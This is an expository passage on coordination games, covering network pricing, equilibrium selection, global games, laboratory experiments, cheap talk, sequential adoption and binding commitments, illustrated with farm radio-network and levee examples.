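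The result is less favourable when users differ and the owner must charge everyone the same price. *Network Externalities* (Page and Lopatka, 1997) reports Economides and Himmelberg's finding that a monopolist's usual incentive to restrict output outweighs its interest in a large network. In Rohlfs's example with a cost of 0.16, the best outcome is for everyone to subscribe, but competing suppliers would serve 80% of the population, and a monopolist charging its most profitable single price, about 0.245, would serve only 57%. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro suggested that an owner might do better by charging little for connection and more for use, because people who value the network highly are then likely to pay more.

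Even an owner who knows what everyone is willing to pay may be unable to afford to charge the ideal prices. Farrell and Klemperer consider a good that needs the agreement of every group. For each group to face the right incentive, its price should be the total cost minus the benefit that its agreement brings to the others. If three groups each value the good at 5 and it costs 12, each group's price is 12 − 10, or 2. The good is worth 15 in total, so it should go ahead, but the owner collects only 6 toward the cost of 12. In general, these prices cover the cost only when the good is worth no more than it costs.

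Potential adopters also have to trust the owner. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that pricing below cost can fail when a deal extends over time and the parties can't enforce a contract. Ercole's hospital is in this position. It has the motive and the money to make full adoption worthwhile, but the doctors may reasonably doubt that it will pay.

Many networks have no owner. Nobody can charge people for speaking English or Esperanto, or pay them to follow a custom. By Liebowitz and Margolis's own reasoning, an unowned network can stay too small, as in the example with 5,000 members. They reply that people who matter to one another can often make their own arrangements. A couple with a VHS recorder can tell the grandparents that videos of the children will come only in that format, and programmers who work together can agree on a language. This is convincing for families and small firms,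 but much less so for a national standard whose benefits are spread thinly over millions of strangers, because none of them gains enough from one more adopter to pay for that person's switch.

Paying adopters for all the benefit they bring to others still doesn't guarantee that a network starts, as Liebowitz and Margolis accept. In the version of the radio network where a farm gains 0.6 a year from each other member and the fee is 2, a farm needs at least four others on the network before joining is worth the fee. If each of the other members also paid a newcomer the 0.6 they gained from it, two others would be enough. But a farm that joined an empty network would benefit no one else, so it would receive nothing and still have to pay the 2.

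## Why groups settle on the worse of two stable outcomes

The radio network has two stable outcomes, one with every farm on it and one with none. Both are Nash equilibria, so we can't predict which one the farms will reach from that concept alone. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, and most of their answers rely on strategic uncertainty. People who are unsure what others will do may prefer the option that is safer for themselves, even if they all know it leads to a worse result.

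### The better outcome and the safer one

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the two standard criteria for choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player is better off in it. It risk-dominates the other if, roughly, it is the better bet for players who have no idea which of the two the others expect.

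Suppose two neighbouring farms could talk by radio if both bought a set. A set costs 6, and the link is worth 10 to each farm.

| | Neighbour buys | Neighbour doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 4 | −6 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 0 |

Both farms prefer the outcome in which both buy, so it is payoff-dominant. But a farm that thinks its neighbour has a 50% chance of buying expects to lose 1 by buying, so not buying is risk-dominant. A farm should buy only if it is more than 60% sure that its neighbour will. If a set cost 2, a farm would need to be only 20% sure, and buying would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

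For two-person games like this one, Harsanyi and Selten's test compares what each player would lose by being the only one to depart from each equilibrium. A farm loses 4 if it backs out while the other buys, and 6 if it buys while the other doesn't. Multiplying the two farms' losses gives 16 for the equilibrium where both buy and 36 for the one where neither does. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, so here it is the one where neither farm buys.

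The test depends partly on payoffs that nobody receives at either equilibrium. If a farm could resell an unused set for 4, the equilibrium payoffs would still be 4 and 0, but a lone buyer would lose only 2. Buying would then be the better choice for a farm that thought its neighbour was more than one-third likely to buy, so buying would become risk-dominant.

When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first because they think rational players will expect one another to choose what is best for all of them. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points out that this is a demanding assumption for a large group. Each player must think the right choice is so obvious that everybody else will probably find it obvious to everybody. That may be a reasonable expectation with one partner, but when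 15 players must all cooperate, a single doubter is enough to make cooperation fail.

### How slight doubts decide the outcome

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little doubt about the payoffs can leave a game with only one equilibrium. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later developed this approach, known as global games, and surveyed it in 2003. The argument works by ruling out choices one step at a time, as the ten-farm radio network can illustrate. The network needs six members and is worth 10 to each.

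Suppose no farm knows exactly what joining the network will cost. Each makes a private estimate that is nearly right. The cost could be above 10, in which case joining is never worthwhile. It could also be below zero, because the sets receive weather forecasts that may be worth more than the price, and then joining is worthwhile even if no other farm joins.

A farm whose estimate is 10 can be certain that farms with higher estimates will stay out. It has no idea how its estimate ranks among the ten, so the number of other farms with lower estimates is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. Even if all of those farms join, the chance that there are at least five of them is five in ten. Joining is therefore worth at most 5 on average, and the farm stays out. A farm with a slightly lower estimate can work this out, so it knows that every farm with a higher estimate than its own will stay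 out, and joining is worth at most 5 on average to it as well. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates until they reach 5.

A similar argument starts from the other end. A farm whose estimate is 0 knows that farms with lower estimates will join, and that there is a five-in-ten chance of at least five such farms. Joining is worth at least 5 on average, so it joins. Farms with slightly higher estimates then join for the same reason, and this continues up to an estimate of 5. So farms must join if their estimate is below 5 and stay out if it is above 5.

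For a network that needs *k* members out of *n*, a farm at the dividing line thinks the chance that enough others will join is (*n* − *k* + 1)/*n*. The rule is therefore to join if

(*n* − *k* + 1)/*n* > cost/benefit

With ten farms and a threshold of six, the left-hand side is 0.5. If the cost is 2, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the farms join. If the cost is 6, the right-hand side is 0.6 and they stay out, even though each would gain 4 if all ten joined.

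All the farms can be sure that a full network would be worthwhile and still fail to form one. Suppose estimates are never wrong by more than 0.1. A farm with an estimate of 6 knows that no other farm's estimate is above 6.2, but a farm with an estimate of 6.2 would have to allow for one of 6.4, and so on. It takes 20 such steps to reach a farm for which joining might never be worthwhile, yet doubt about whether that farm would join spreads back along the chain to farms that are sure a full network would be worthwhile.

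The rule treats every number of other joiners as equally likely, which is different from assuming that each neighbour tosses a coin. If the network needed nine of the ten farms, a farm that joined would need at least eight of its nine neighbours to join too. The chance of that is 20% under the rule but only 2% with coin tosses.

| Farms needed out of ten | Highest cost at which farms join (benefit 10) |
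|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |

More farms make the network easier to start if the threshold stays the same. With 20 farms and a threshold of six, farms join at any cost below 7.5. If the threshold is always 60% of the group, the highest cost at which farms join falls towards 4 as the group grows. If every farm must join, a group of 100 will do so only if the cost is below 0.1.

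The global games argument doesn't work for the levee, because a farm can become less willing to contribute as more farms do. Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, explains that global games normally require players to become more willing to join as others join, which is the case when only those who join can benefit. The levee meets this requirement only if it needs every farm to contribute.

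### Rare mistakes and long waits

Other theories don't assume that people reason so far ahead. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, studied populations in which people mostly respond to what others did recently but occasionally make mistakes. Over a long enough period, such a population spends most of its time at the equilibrium that is hardest for mistakes to upset.

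Suppose ten farms decide each year whether to rent a radio, and each is then paired at random with another. As before, a radio costs 6, and a working link is worth 10 to each partner. Each farm makes the best choice given last year's choices, but has a 10% chance of doing the opposite.

If no farm has a radio, seven must rent one by mistake in the same year before everyone wants one, which happens about once in 110,000 years. If all ten have radios, four mistakes in the same year are enough to make the rest give theirs up, which happens about once in 78 years. The farms will therefore spend nearly all their time without radios, which is also the risk-dominant outcome.

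With 100 farms, it takes 40 simultaneous mistakes to bring the arrangement down, which would take about 340 trillion years to happen. Starting the arrangement would take far longer. In practice, a population of this size will stay wherever it started, whatever the theory predicts for the very long run. Dong and Wu note that the economist Glenn Ellison made this point in 1993, and that he also found the waits are much shorter if people deal with only a few neighbours.

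Suppose the 100 farms form a ring around a lake. Each talks only to the farms on either side, and each of those links is worth 5. If a set costs 4, a farm needs only one neighbour with a radio to make renting worthwhile. In any year there is about a 60% chance that two adjacent farms will rent sets by mistake. Each then gives the other a reason to keep its set and gives the next farm along a reason to rent one. Without further mistakes, radios reach the whole lake in 49 years. If a set costs 6, a farm needs both neighbours to have radios, so the process runs in reverse. Even if every other farm has a radio, two adjacent farms without them can lead all the rest to give theirs up.

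The results also depend on which mistakes people make. In the network that needs six of the ten farms, it takes as many mistakes to start the network as to destroy it, whether membership costs 2 or 6. The number of mistakes alone therefore favours neither outcome. The membership cost matters again if people make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it.

### Surviving and winning out

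Dong and Wu model financial institutions that use a government's bonds as standard collateral. They assume that each institution reconsiders its choice at random times and usually picks the more profitable option. An institution is less likely to choose wrongly when it would lose more by doing so.

Under this assumption, the long-run outcome is the one with the highest potential. A network's potential is the sum of what each member gains or loses by joining, with members added one at a time. In the radio network, the first five members each lose the cost, and the next five each gain 10 minus the cost. If the cost is 2, the sum is −10 + 40, or 30. If it is 6, the sum is −30 + 20, or −10. An empty network has a potential of zero, so the long-run outcome is the full network at a cost of 2 and the empty network at a cost of 6. The outcome switches at a cost of 5, as in the global game.

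Institutions in Dong and Wu's model have different costs. An institution adopts the bond if its cost is less than the bond's quality multiplied by the share of institutions already using it. Suppose the share of institutions with costs below *c* is *c*²/(1 + *c*²), so that a fifth have costs below 0.5, half have costs below 1 and four fifths have costs below 2.

| Quality of the bond | Critical mass | Size of an established network | Long-run outcome |
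|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | none | none | no adoption |
| 2.1 | 35% | 65% | no adoption |
| 2.5 | 20% | 80% | 80% adoption |

A network can survive if quality is at least 2, but it wins in the long run only if quality is above about 2.18. Dong and Wu proved that, for a broad class of single-peaked cost distributions, the quality needed to win is higher than the quality needed to survive, but less than twice as high. At the lowest quality that lets a network survive, the benefits of joining just cover the last member's costs. In any smaller network of the same quality, the benefits would not have covered the last member's costs, and the potential includes all those earlier losses.

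At a quality of 2.1, an established network therefore resists small disturbances even though it is unlikely to prevail in the long run. Dong and Wu also show that over any fixed period, a large population with few mistakes closely follows the path set by its starting point. A bond in this range could remain the standard for longer than any of its users will be around. Rewarding adopters for the benefit they bring to others would lower both thresholds.

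### Large groups and pairs

The best-known laboratory test of these ideas is a game in which one person can hold back an entire group. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

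Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone earns the most at 7. After each round, the students usually learned only the lowest effort chosen.

First choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. 84% chose it immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. These students knew which outcome was best and had just seen the group come close to it, so confusion is a poor explanation for the collapse.

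In pairs, by contrast, 90% of students who kept the same partner reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Crawford reports that when students changed partners every round, their choices drifted without any clear trend.

The rule for the radio network explains much of this pattern. Another unit of effort costs $0.10 and returns $0.20, but only if everyone else matches it, so the ratio of cost to benefit is one half. Under the rule, the chance that everyone else will match it in a group of 15 is 1 in 15, which strongly favours low effort. In a pair the chance is one half, which favours neither outcome and fits the drifting choices of students who changed partners. The rule doesn't explain why fixed pairs succeeded. A student with a fixed partner can accept a low payoff in one round to encourage higher effort in the next, and Crawford found signs of this reasoning only in fixed pairs.

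Crawford explains the fall in effort in large groups as a learning process. If everyone is choosing the highest effort and one person lowers theirs, the others do better by matching that lower level, and no one can bring the group back up alone. Small departures therefore push the group's effort down but not up.

Van Huyck and colleagues later ran a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, so one cautious person could no longer lower everyone's payoff. Groups of nine then nearly always settled on the median from their first round. In the lowest-effort game, by contrast, effort in large groups fell regardless of where it started.

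### How groups climb

Most real networks need many members but not everyone. In *Coordination and Information in Critical Mass Games*, Devetag studied groups of seven choosing among projects that needed different numbers of people. In each of 14 rounds, a player picked a number from 1 to 7 and earned that many points if at least that many players picked it, and nothing otherwise. Picking 1 guaranteed one point, but picking 7 earned seven points only if the whole group picked it.

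When players saw everyone's choices after each round, seven of 12 groups reached the best equilibrium, with everyone choosing 7. Nine of 12 groups reached it in a version where each extra person who picked a successful number also added a point for everyone who had picked it. No group reached it when players learned only the median choice or only their own payoff.

The assumption that every number of joiners is equally likely predicts where groups start better than where they finish. Compare any two numbers, and suppose every division of the other six players between them is equally likely. Picking 4 is then worth 16/7 on average, picking 3 or 5 is worth 15/7, and picking 1 or 7 is worth only 1. First-round choices did cluster at 3 and 4, and most of the groups that saw only the median settled there. Groups with full information often moved higher, and several rose one number at a time to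 7.

Some players seem to have deliberately tried to lead the others. Players in successful groups chose 7 more often than those in unsuccessful groups, even before it was profitable. They were especially likely to try it after a round in which they earned nothing, when they had less to lose. Devetag interprets these choices as signals to the other players, which would work only if those players could see them.

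*Overcoming coordination failure in a critical mass game* reports an experiment in which players chose an action and could then pay to reveal it to their group. None of the groups escaped coordination failure when revealing was expensive, but half did when it was cheap. A model in which players learn from past rounds could predict which groups would escape only if it also assumed that players were farsighted, liked risk or cared about others.

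### When everyone must contribute

The strongest evidence against groups settling on the safer outcome comes from games in which four players had to reach a threshold of one, two, three or four contributions. Bolle analysed 32 rounds, eight at each threshold, with new groups every round. When all four players had to contribute, the game was a stag hunt, and most players contributed.

| Cost as a share of benefit | Contribution rate when all four were needed | Implied rate of success |
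|---|---|---|
| 40% for every player | 74% to 81% | 36% |
| 22.5% to 30% | 93% to nearly 100% | 83% |
| 10% to 40% | 88% to 98% | 75% |

The last column, which assumes that players chose independently, shows how groups can fail even when most players contribute. When every player's cost was 40% of the benefit, about three quarters contributed, but a typical group would still have failed more often than it succeeded.

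Bolle concludes that risk dominance and global games both predict no contributions in all three rows. That conclusion is correct for the first row. Under the rule for the radio network, four players who must all contribute will do so only if the cost is below a quarter of the benefit, so no one should have contributed at a cost of 40%. In a mirror-image version, where players had to hold back to avoid a loss, a similar share cooperated (70% to 74%).

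The other two rows are less damaging to the theories. When costs are unequal, the potential calculation favours contributing if the four costs total less than one player's benefit. That benefit was 20, and the costs totalled 21 in the second row and 20 in the third. Global games therefore only narrowly favour giving nothing in the second row and favour neither outcome in the third.

Risk dominance favours contributing in the second of those rows but not in the first. For larger groups, Harsanyi and Selten's procedure starts from the belief that a player whose cost is a share *r* of the benefit will contribute with probability 1 − *r*. In the second row, every player would then have at least a 38% chance that the other three contribute, which is enough to justify a cost of at most 30% of the benefit. In the first row, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which is too low to justify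 a cost of 40%.

Bolle explains the results by assuming that people differ in which outcome they consider appropriate. When all four players were needed, the model places about 75% of people in groups that always contribute, about 20% in a group that contributes roughly two thirds of the time, and 5% in a group that never contributes. No theory of equilibrium selection would predict this mixture. Contributions also rose in later rounds when everyone's cost was 40%, so players were moving away from the safer outcome.

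### How far the theories predict behaviour

Selection theories are better at predicting which changes make cooperation easier than at predicting what a particular group will do. Lower costs helped in the lowest-effort game, as the theories predict. But results from other experiments conflict even on the effect of group size. Global games predict that larger groups will be more cautious, because everyone has to join. Yet Bolle cites a study by Nick Feltovich and Philip Grossman of stag hunts with two to seven players, in which about a third contributed without communication, whatever the group's size.

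Direct tests of global games have also produced mixed results. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, imitated an attack on a currency, which succeeds only if enough traders join in. In theory, this game can have more than one equilibrium when all players see the same accurate information about the economy, but only one when they see just private estimates. In the experiment, both kinds of players attacked on one side of a cut-off and held back on the other. According to Bolle, the 2004 version of the study found behaviour close to the global-games prediction. He also cites two later experiments that found clear departures from it, including one by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) in which players sometimes learned to reach the better outcome.

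People seem to weigh both the size of the reward and the risk of missing it. Claudia Keser, Irina Suleymanova and Christian Wey (2012) studied a choice between two technologies, one of which was better for everyone if they all adopted it. They measured a technology's riskiness by its critical mass, and found that payoff dominance and risk dominance both helped to explain what people chose.

Suppose one kind of radio is worth 3 to its only user, rising steadily to 6 as everyone adopts it, while another kind rises from 0 to 8 in the same way. The second is worth choosing only if at least 55% of others use it, whereas the first needs only 45%. A buyer who expects an even split should therefore choose the first, although everyone would be better off if they all chose the second. The second would be easier to launch if it were more useful to its first few users, even if it were worth no more once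 everyone had it.

Coordination failure may also be less common than its best-known experiment suggests. In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) review the laboratory studies that followed the early work of van Huyck and colleagues and conclude that failure is likely to be the exception. This conclusion is less certain outside the laboratory, because groups in experiments are usually small, know exactly what each outcome pays and can try again a few minutes later with little to lose. A farmer who has paid for a radio that nobody answers may be unwilling to try again the next year.

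## What talk, going first and binding promises can each do

Binding promises could get the ten farms out of a bad equilibrium, but such promises are hard to arrange and undo. More simply, the farms can tell one another what they intend to do, or a few can go first while the rest watch.

### When "I will join" is believable

Economists call statements that are free to make and bind nobody cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) applies two tests to a statement of intent. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listeners believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants them to believe it only when it is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests, because the speaker always wants the other player to cooperate and never wants to cooperate. "I will join the radio network" does much better, because a farmer who expects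 the neighbours to believe it and follow will want to join, and a farmer who plans to stay out gains nothing by persuading them to join.

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player may want to keep a promise if it is believed, yet also want to make it when planning to break it. In his version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing, and the other gets 8 because nobody else is after the rabbits. Even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits therefore wants the other to hunt stag, and would say "I will hunt stag" just as an honest hunter would. Aumann concluded that the statement conveys no information.

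Joseph Farrell had replied in 1988 that the force of this argument depends on when the speaker decides. A hunter who has already settled on rabbits has a reason to lie. But a hunter who speaks before deciding may think, "If she believed me, I'll get 9 from the stag and only 8 from rabbits." Farrell found Aumann's objection compelling in the first case but thought it unclear whether it held in the second.

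In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested the objection with two games that differed only in the payoff from the safe option. In both games, the players got 1,000 points each if they both took the risky option, and a player who took it alone got nothing. In some sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do.

| Payoff from the safe option | Both took the risk, no messages | Both took the risk, with messages | Choices that were risky after both announced the risk |
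|---|---|---|---|
| 800 whatever the partner does | 2% | 70% | over 96% |
| 900 if the partner takes the risk, 700 if not | 5.5% | 18.5% | under 50% |

Players were about equally likely in both games to say they would choose the risky option. In the second game, where a player who chose the safe option gained from misleading the other, players broke most of their agreements. The radio network resembles the first game, because a farm that stays out gets 0 whatever its neighbours do.

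Talk helped much more in a second experiment. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, used games like Aumann's but let only one player send a message, in writing. Pairs reached the best outcome 86% of the time, compared with 16% without messages. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, the figure was only 38%, which was not significantly different from having no messages under the most cautious statistical test. The order affected how people played, as Farrell suspected, although it didn't change the payoffs.

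Honesty alone doesn't explain the high figure, because in a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten of them did. The payoffs don't explain why the two experiments had different results either, because Charness also ran Clark and colleagues' second game and players reached the best outcome 84% of the time. The gap may come from having one speaker instead of two, from writing by hand, or from differences between the students. But in an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, players succeeded 90% of the time when both sent messages, 53% when only one did and never when neither did.

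Talk also helps larger groups. In Blume and Ortmann (2007), *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, groups of nine played the lowest-effort game and the version based on median effort. Before each of eight rounds, every player announced a number from 1 to 7, and everyone saw how many had announced each number. The announcements helped groups reach the highest effort in both games, even though the players rarely all announced the same number.

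In *Communication in Games*, a survey of such experiments, Agranov concludes that talk generally works better in pairs than in larger groups, though she knows of no study that has tested this directly. She also finds that talk achieves little when only one of two players stands to gain from the better outcome. If some farms would barely benefit from the radio, the others' enthusiasm may not reassure anyone.

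### Why the same words are weaker for the levee

A farmer who doesn't plan to pay still wants the levee, so they have a reason to say "I will pay" if that would encourage hesitant neighbours. A farmer who would pay if the levee depended on it may say they won't, hoping that another farmer will fill the gap. Neighbours have reason to doubt both statements. Even a truthful promise can discourage others from paying, because a farmer who believes six others will pay has no reason to pay too.

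Christoph Feldhaus and Julia Stauf tested the second kind of statement in a volunteer's dilemma with three players, one of whom could send a message. Agranov reports that most senders said they did not intend to volunteer. One of the other two players then usually volunteered, so the group had a volunteer more often, but all the gains went to the sender.

Experiments with thresholds give similar results. In Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (1991), two of three players had to contribute, and each could first send one of two messages. Players paid close attention to the messages they received but were less systematic about the ones they sent, and the results were mixed. *How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Threshold Public Goods Games* (Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy, 2017) again used groups of three and compared binary messages, numbers from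 a wider range, and free text chat. Only chat produced significant gains, which were as large as theory allows when players don't know one another's costs.

If people can only say yes or no to contributing, three may volunteer when the group needs two. Chat lets them work out who should drop out. Van de Kragt and colleagues' groups also used conversation to name their contributors. When people disagree about who should contribute, it may help to let only one of them speak. Agranov cites an experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. They coordinated 48% of the time without communicating, 55% when both announced a plan, and 95% when only one did.

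### Going first

A farm that doubts what its neighbours say may still believe the choices it sees them make. Suppose the farms decide about the radio in a fixed order, each farm sees the earlier choices, and nobody can reverse a choice. We can find the outcome by starting from the last farm and working backwards, a method called backward induction.

The tenth farm joins if at least five others have. The ninth knows this, so it joins if at least four have, because its own set will make five and the tenth farm will complete the network. By the same reasoning, the eighth farm needs three members before it, the seventh two and the sixth one. The fifth needs none, so it joins regardless of what the first four did, and the last five follow. The first four foresee this and join as well, so all ten farms join.

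This holds at any cost below 10. If the farms chose simultaneously and thought every number of joiners equally likely, they would stay out at any cost above 5.

For the levee, the same method gives a different result. If the first four farms don't pay, the contributions of all six remaining farms are needed, and each does better to pay 2 than to lose the levee. The first four know this, so they don't pay. They get 10 each, and the six that pay get 8 each. Moving in order settles who pays and avoids wasted contributions, but it favors the farms that move first.

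This outcome also requires refusals to be final. Farms can't get their money back once they've paid, but they can usually change their minds after refusing. If the first four can still pay later, the others may wait for them, and all the farms may wait until it's too late.

Backward induction also requires each farm to trust the reasoning of every farm after it. Suppose the radio costs 2 and needs all ten farms. The first farm should join only if it thinks each of the other nine is at least 84% likely to follow, the same confidence it would need if everyone chose at once. Each farm that joins lowers the confidence the next one needs, so the sixth farm, having seen five join, only has to think each of the remaining four is at least 67% likely to follow.

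### When firms don't know who wants to switch

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner applied this reasoning to industries that might be stuck with an old technical standard. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), they showed that if firms have identical preferences, know everything about one another and decide in sequence, they all switch whenever all of them would gain by switching together.

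The result changes when firms are unsure how much the others want the new standard. Keen firms switch at once, and less keen ones wait to see whether anyone else does. If every firm waits, nobody switches, even though all would gain.

Suppose two farms could set up a radio link, and each radio costs 4. Each farm knows how much the link is worth to it, but knows only that its neighbour's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Each can buy this month or next, and a farm that waits can see whether its neighbour has bought.

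A farm that buys first has a 60% chance of getting the link, because the neighbour will follow if it values the link at more than 4. A farm that values the link at 8 can therefore expect to gain 0.6 × 8 − 4, or 0.8, from buying first. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that the neighbour values the link at more than 8 and buys first, which would bring a gain of 4, so waiting is also worth 0.8. So farms with values above 8 buy at once, and those with values between 4 and 8 wait and buy only if the neighbour does.

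Both farms would gain from the link 36% of the time. But 16% of the time, both values are between 4 and 8, and each farm waits for the other. So nearly half of the worthwhile links are never made, although either farm could start one by buying a set.

In this example, a short conversation would be enough, because each farm could say whether it would buy if the other did, and neither has anything to gain by lying. Farrell and Saloner also found that talk removes inertia when both firms want the change, but can make it worse when the firms disagree, because a reluctant firm can discourage an eager one by voicing its opposition.

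### When nobody can be sure of being on time

Even firms that know everything about one another can fail to adopt a standard they all want. In *Adoption of standards under uncertainty*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005) studied firms that choose a target date but can't control exactly when they will be ready. A firm that is ready early pays to support the standard while it waits for the others.

Suppose two farms plan to rent radios for 6 a year, and a working link is worth 10 a year to each. While one waits for the other, it loses 6 a year. Once both sets work, it gains 4 a year. Moving the target date forward by a day brings an extra day of gains if the farm would have been last, and an extra day of losses if it would have been first. If *q* is its chance of being last, the two balance when

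4*q* = 6(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 0.6. Each farm therefore wants at least a 60% chance of being last. They can't both have that, so each would keep choosing a later date than the other, and the only equilibrium is for neither to start. If the rent were 2, each would be content with a 20% chance of being last, and both could go ahead.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz define a firm's support ratio as *c*/(*c* + *d*), where *c* is the firm's loss while it waits and *d* is its gain once everyone is ready. If the standard needs every firm, patient firms can adopt it only if their support ratios add up to less than one. The size of the possible delays doesn't matter, so a delay of a few days can do as much harm as one of a year. Paying for better scheduling doesn't help unless it removes all uncertainty.

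For the ten-farm network that needs six members, this method gives a limit of 5 on the yearly fee, the same as in the global games argument. When a farm's set starts working, it is equally likely to be in any position from first to tenth. The network is large enough in five of those ten cases, so the farm can expect half of the benefit at that moment. In the global games argument the farms are unsure of the costs, whereas here they know the costs but can't guarantee the date their sets will start working.

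Ostrovsky and Schwarz also reconcile this with Farrell and Saloner's more hopeful result. If firms can see who has adopted and can follow quickly, the sequential argument applies and a standard that everyone wants succeeds. If adoption takes years, a firm that goes first may wait a long time for the others, and the timing problem returns. Going first is therefore much more useful for a phone app than for a new kind of factory.

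Firms can reduce the problem with penalties for lateness. If the later of the two farms had to pay the earlier one 2 for every year of delay, each would be content with a 40% chance of being last, and the link would become possible. A shared deadline, such as Christmas or an annual trade show, can have a similar effect because a firm that is slightly late loses a whole year's sales. The World Wide Web Consortium has engineers from interested firms develop a web standard together, so they can follow one another's progress and many firms are ready to use the standard when it comes out.

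### Binding promises

An unconditional promise binds its maker whatever anyone else does. If five farms bind themselves to join the radio network, the others face no risk, but a smaller group may just lose its money. The table shows how many binding promises are needed if the remaining farms choose at the same time and consider every possible number of joiners among them equally likely.

| Farms already bound | Highest cost at which the others join (benefit 10) |
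|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 10 |

If the radio costs 6, a single farm that binds itself loses 6, because the others still stay out. If a second farm also binds itself, all ten join and each gains 4. A farm therefore has little reason to promise first unless it's confident that another will follow.

A conditional promise avoids this loss. A farm can promise to join if at least one other farm also binds itself, and it owes nothing if none does. An assurance contract extends this idea to a whole group.

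Sometimes people want a rule that binds everyone, including themselves. Schelling's article on hockey helmets quotes a player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. He wanted the rule to change what the other players did, not to control himself, since he could have worn a helmet at any time.

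How long players need a helmet rule depends on why they go without helmets. Suppose a helmet is worth 5 to a player in safety, but the ridicule he suffers if he is the only one wearing one is worth −7. He loses 2 by wearing it alone and gains 5 if everyone wears one. This is a stag hunt, so the league could drop the rule once helmets were normal.

Suppose instead that there is no ridicule, but a bareheaded player sees better and gains an advantage worth 7 over players in helmets. Each player then does better without a helmet whatever the others do, although all would be safer if everyone wore one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the league would have to keep enforcing the helmet rule. Schelling mentions both vanity and the fear of a disadvantage, so the players' real situation may combine the two games.

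### Forfeits agreed before play

Groups without a governing body, such as a league, can agree on their own penalties. *Preplay Losing Contracts* analyses agreements in which players lose something if they don't cooperate. In one example, two suspects agree before questioning that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. Both then stay silent and serve one year each, whereas without the agreement both would confess and serve five.

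The farms could use such a contract against mosquitoes. Spraying always leaves a farm 1 worse off than not spraying, so the forfeit has to be larger than 1. If a farm that doesn't spray forfeits 1.5, spraying is better by 0.5 whatever the others do. All ten then spray, each gains 8, and nobody forfeits anything.

Sharing the forfeit among the other players instead of destroying it can remove the incentive to cooperate. In one three-player example in the paper, each defector pays a fine of 2 to another player. When everybody defects, each player pays 2 and receives 2, so the fines cancel out. A player who switched to cooperating would save the 2 they pay but lose the 2 they receive, so universal defection remains stable.

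The paper extends the idea to its version of a threshold public good, in which extra contributions are useful. Extra contributions to the levee aren't, so a contract that made all ten farms pay 2 would waste four contributions. The farms could instead agree that each will pay 1.2 or forfeit 2. A farm would then be better off paying even if it expected the levee to fail, and each would end up with 8.8.

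A farm might still refuse to sign and leave the others to build the levee. The paper's solution is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Then a farm that refuses gets no levee, and a farm that signs risks nothing, so signing is the best choice.

However, this depends on the contract being the only one on offer. If one farm refuses, the other nine can still gain by sharing the cost among themselves, at about 1.33 each. A farm that foresees this has reason to hold out for a free levee. The nine would have to convince it that they would go without a levee rather than pay its share, and they would be tempted to break that promise. The radio network doesn't have this problem, because a farm that stays out of both the contract and the network gets nothing.

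Any such contract also needs someone to check what players did and to collect the forfeits. Players without the money to pay may have to owe the forfeit as a debt.

### When commitment is worth having

Binding commitments can work less well than talk when only those who join benefit. Chang (2020), in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, compared commitments with talk among people who don't know how much others value a project. With binding contributions, the keenest people go first to draw in the rest. But in a moderately keen group, each person can end up waiting for another to commit, like the two farms that each waited for the other to buy a radio, so every equilibrium is inefficient.

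With enough rounds of talk, Chang found an equilibrium that avoids the waste. Everyone who would join if all the others did says so at the start. Those who need more participants than remain then withdraw, round by round, until everyone left is willing to join. People can be frank early on because they can still withdraw later.

In Chang's model, talk about a public good conveys nothing because everybody wants to encourage the others, and binding contributions may do better. The chat experiment showed that talking about such goods does help real people, but a contract is more useful to the levee farms than to the radio farms. Once the levee farms have agreed who will pay, a binding promise protects the agreement against any farm that tries to leave part of the cost to the others.

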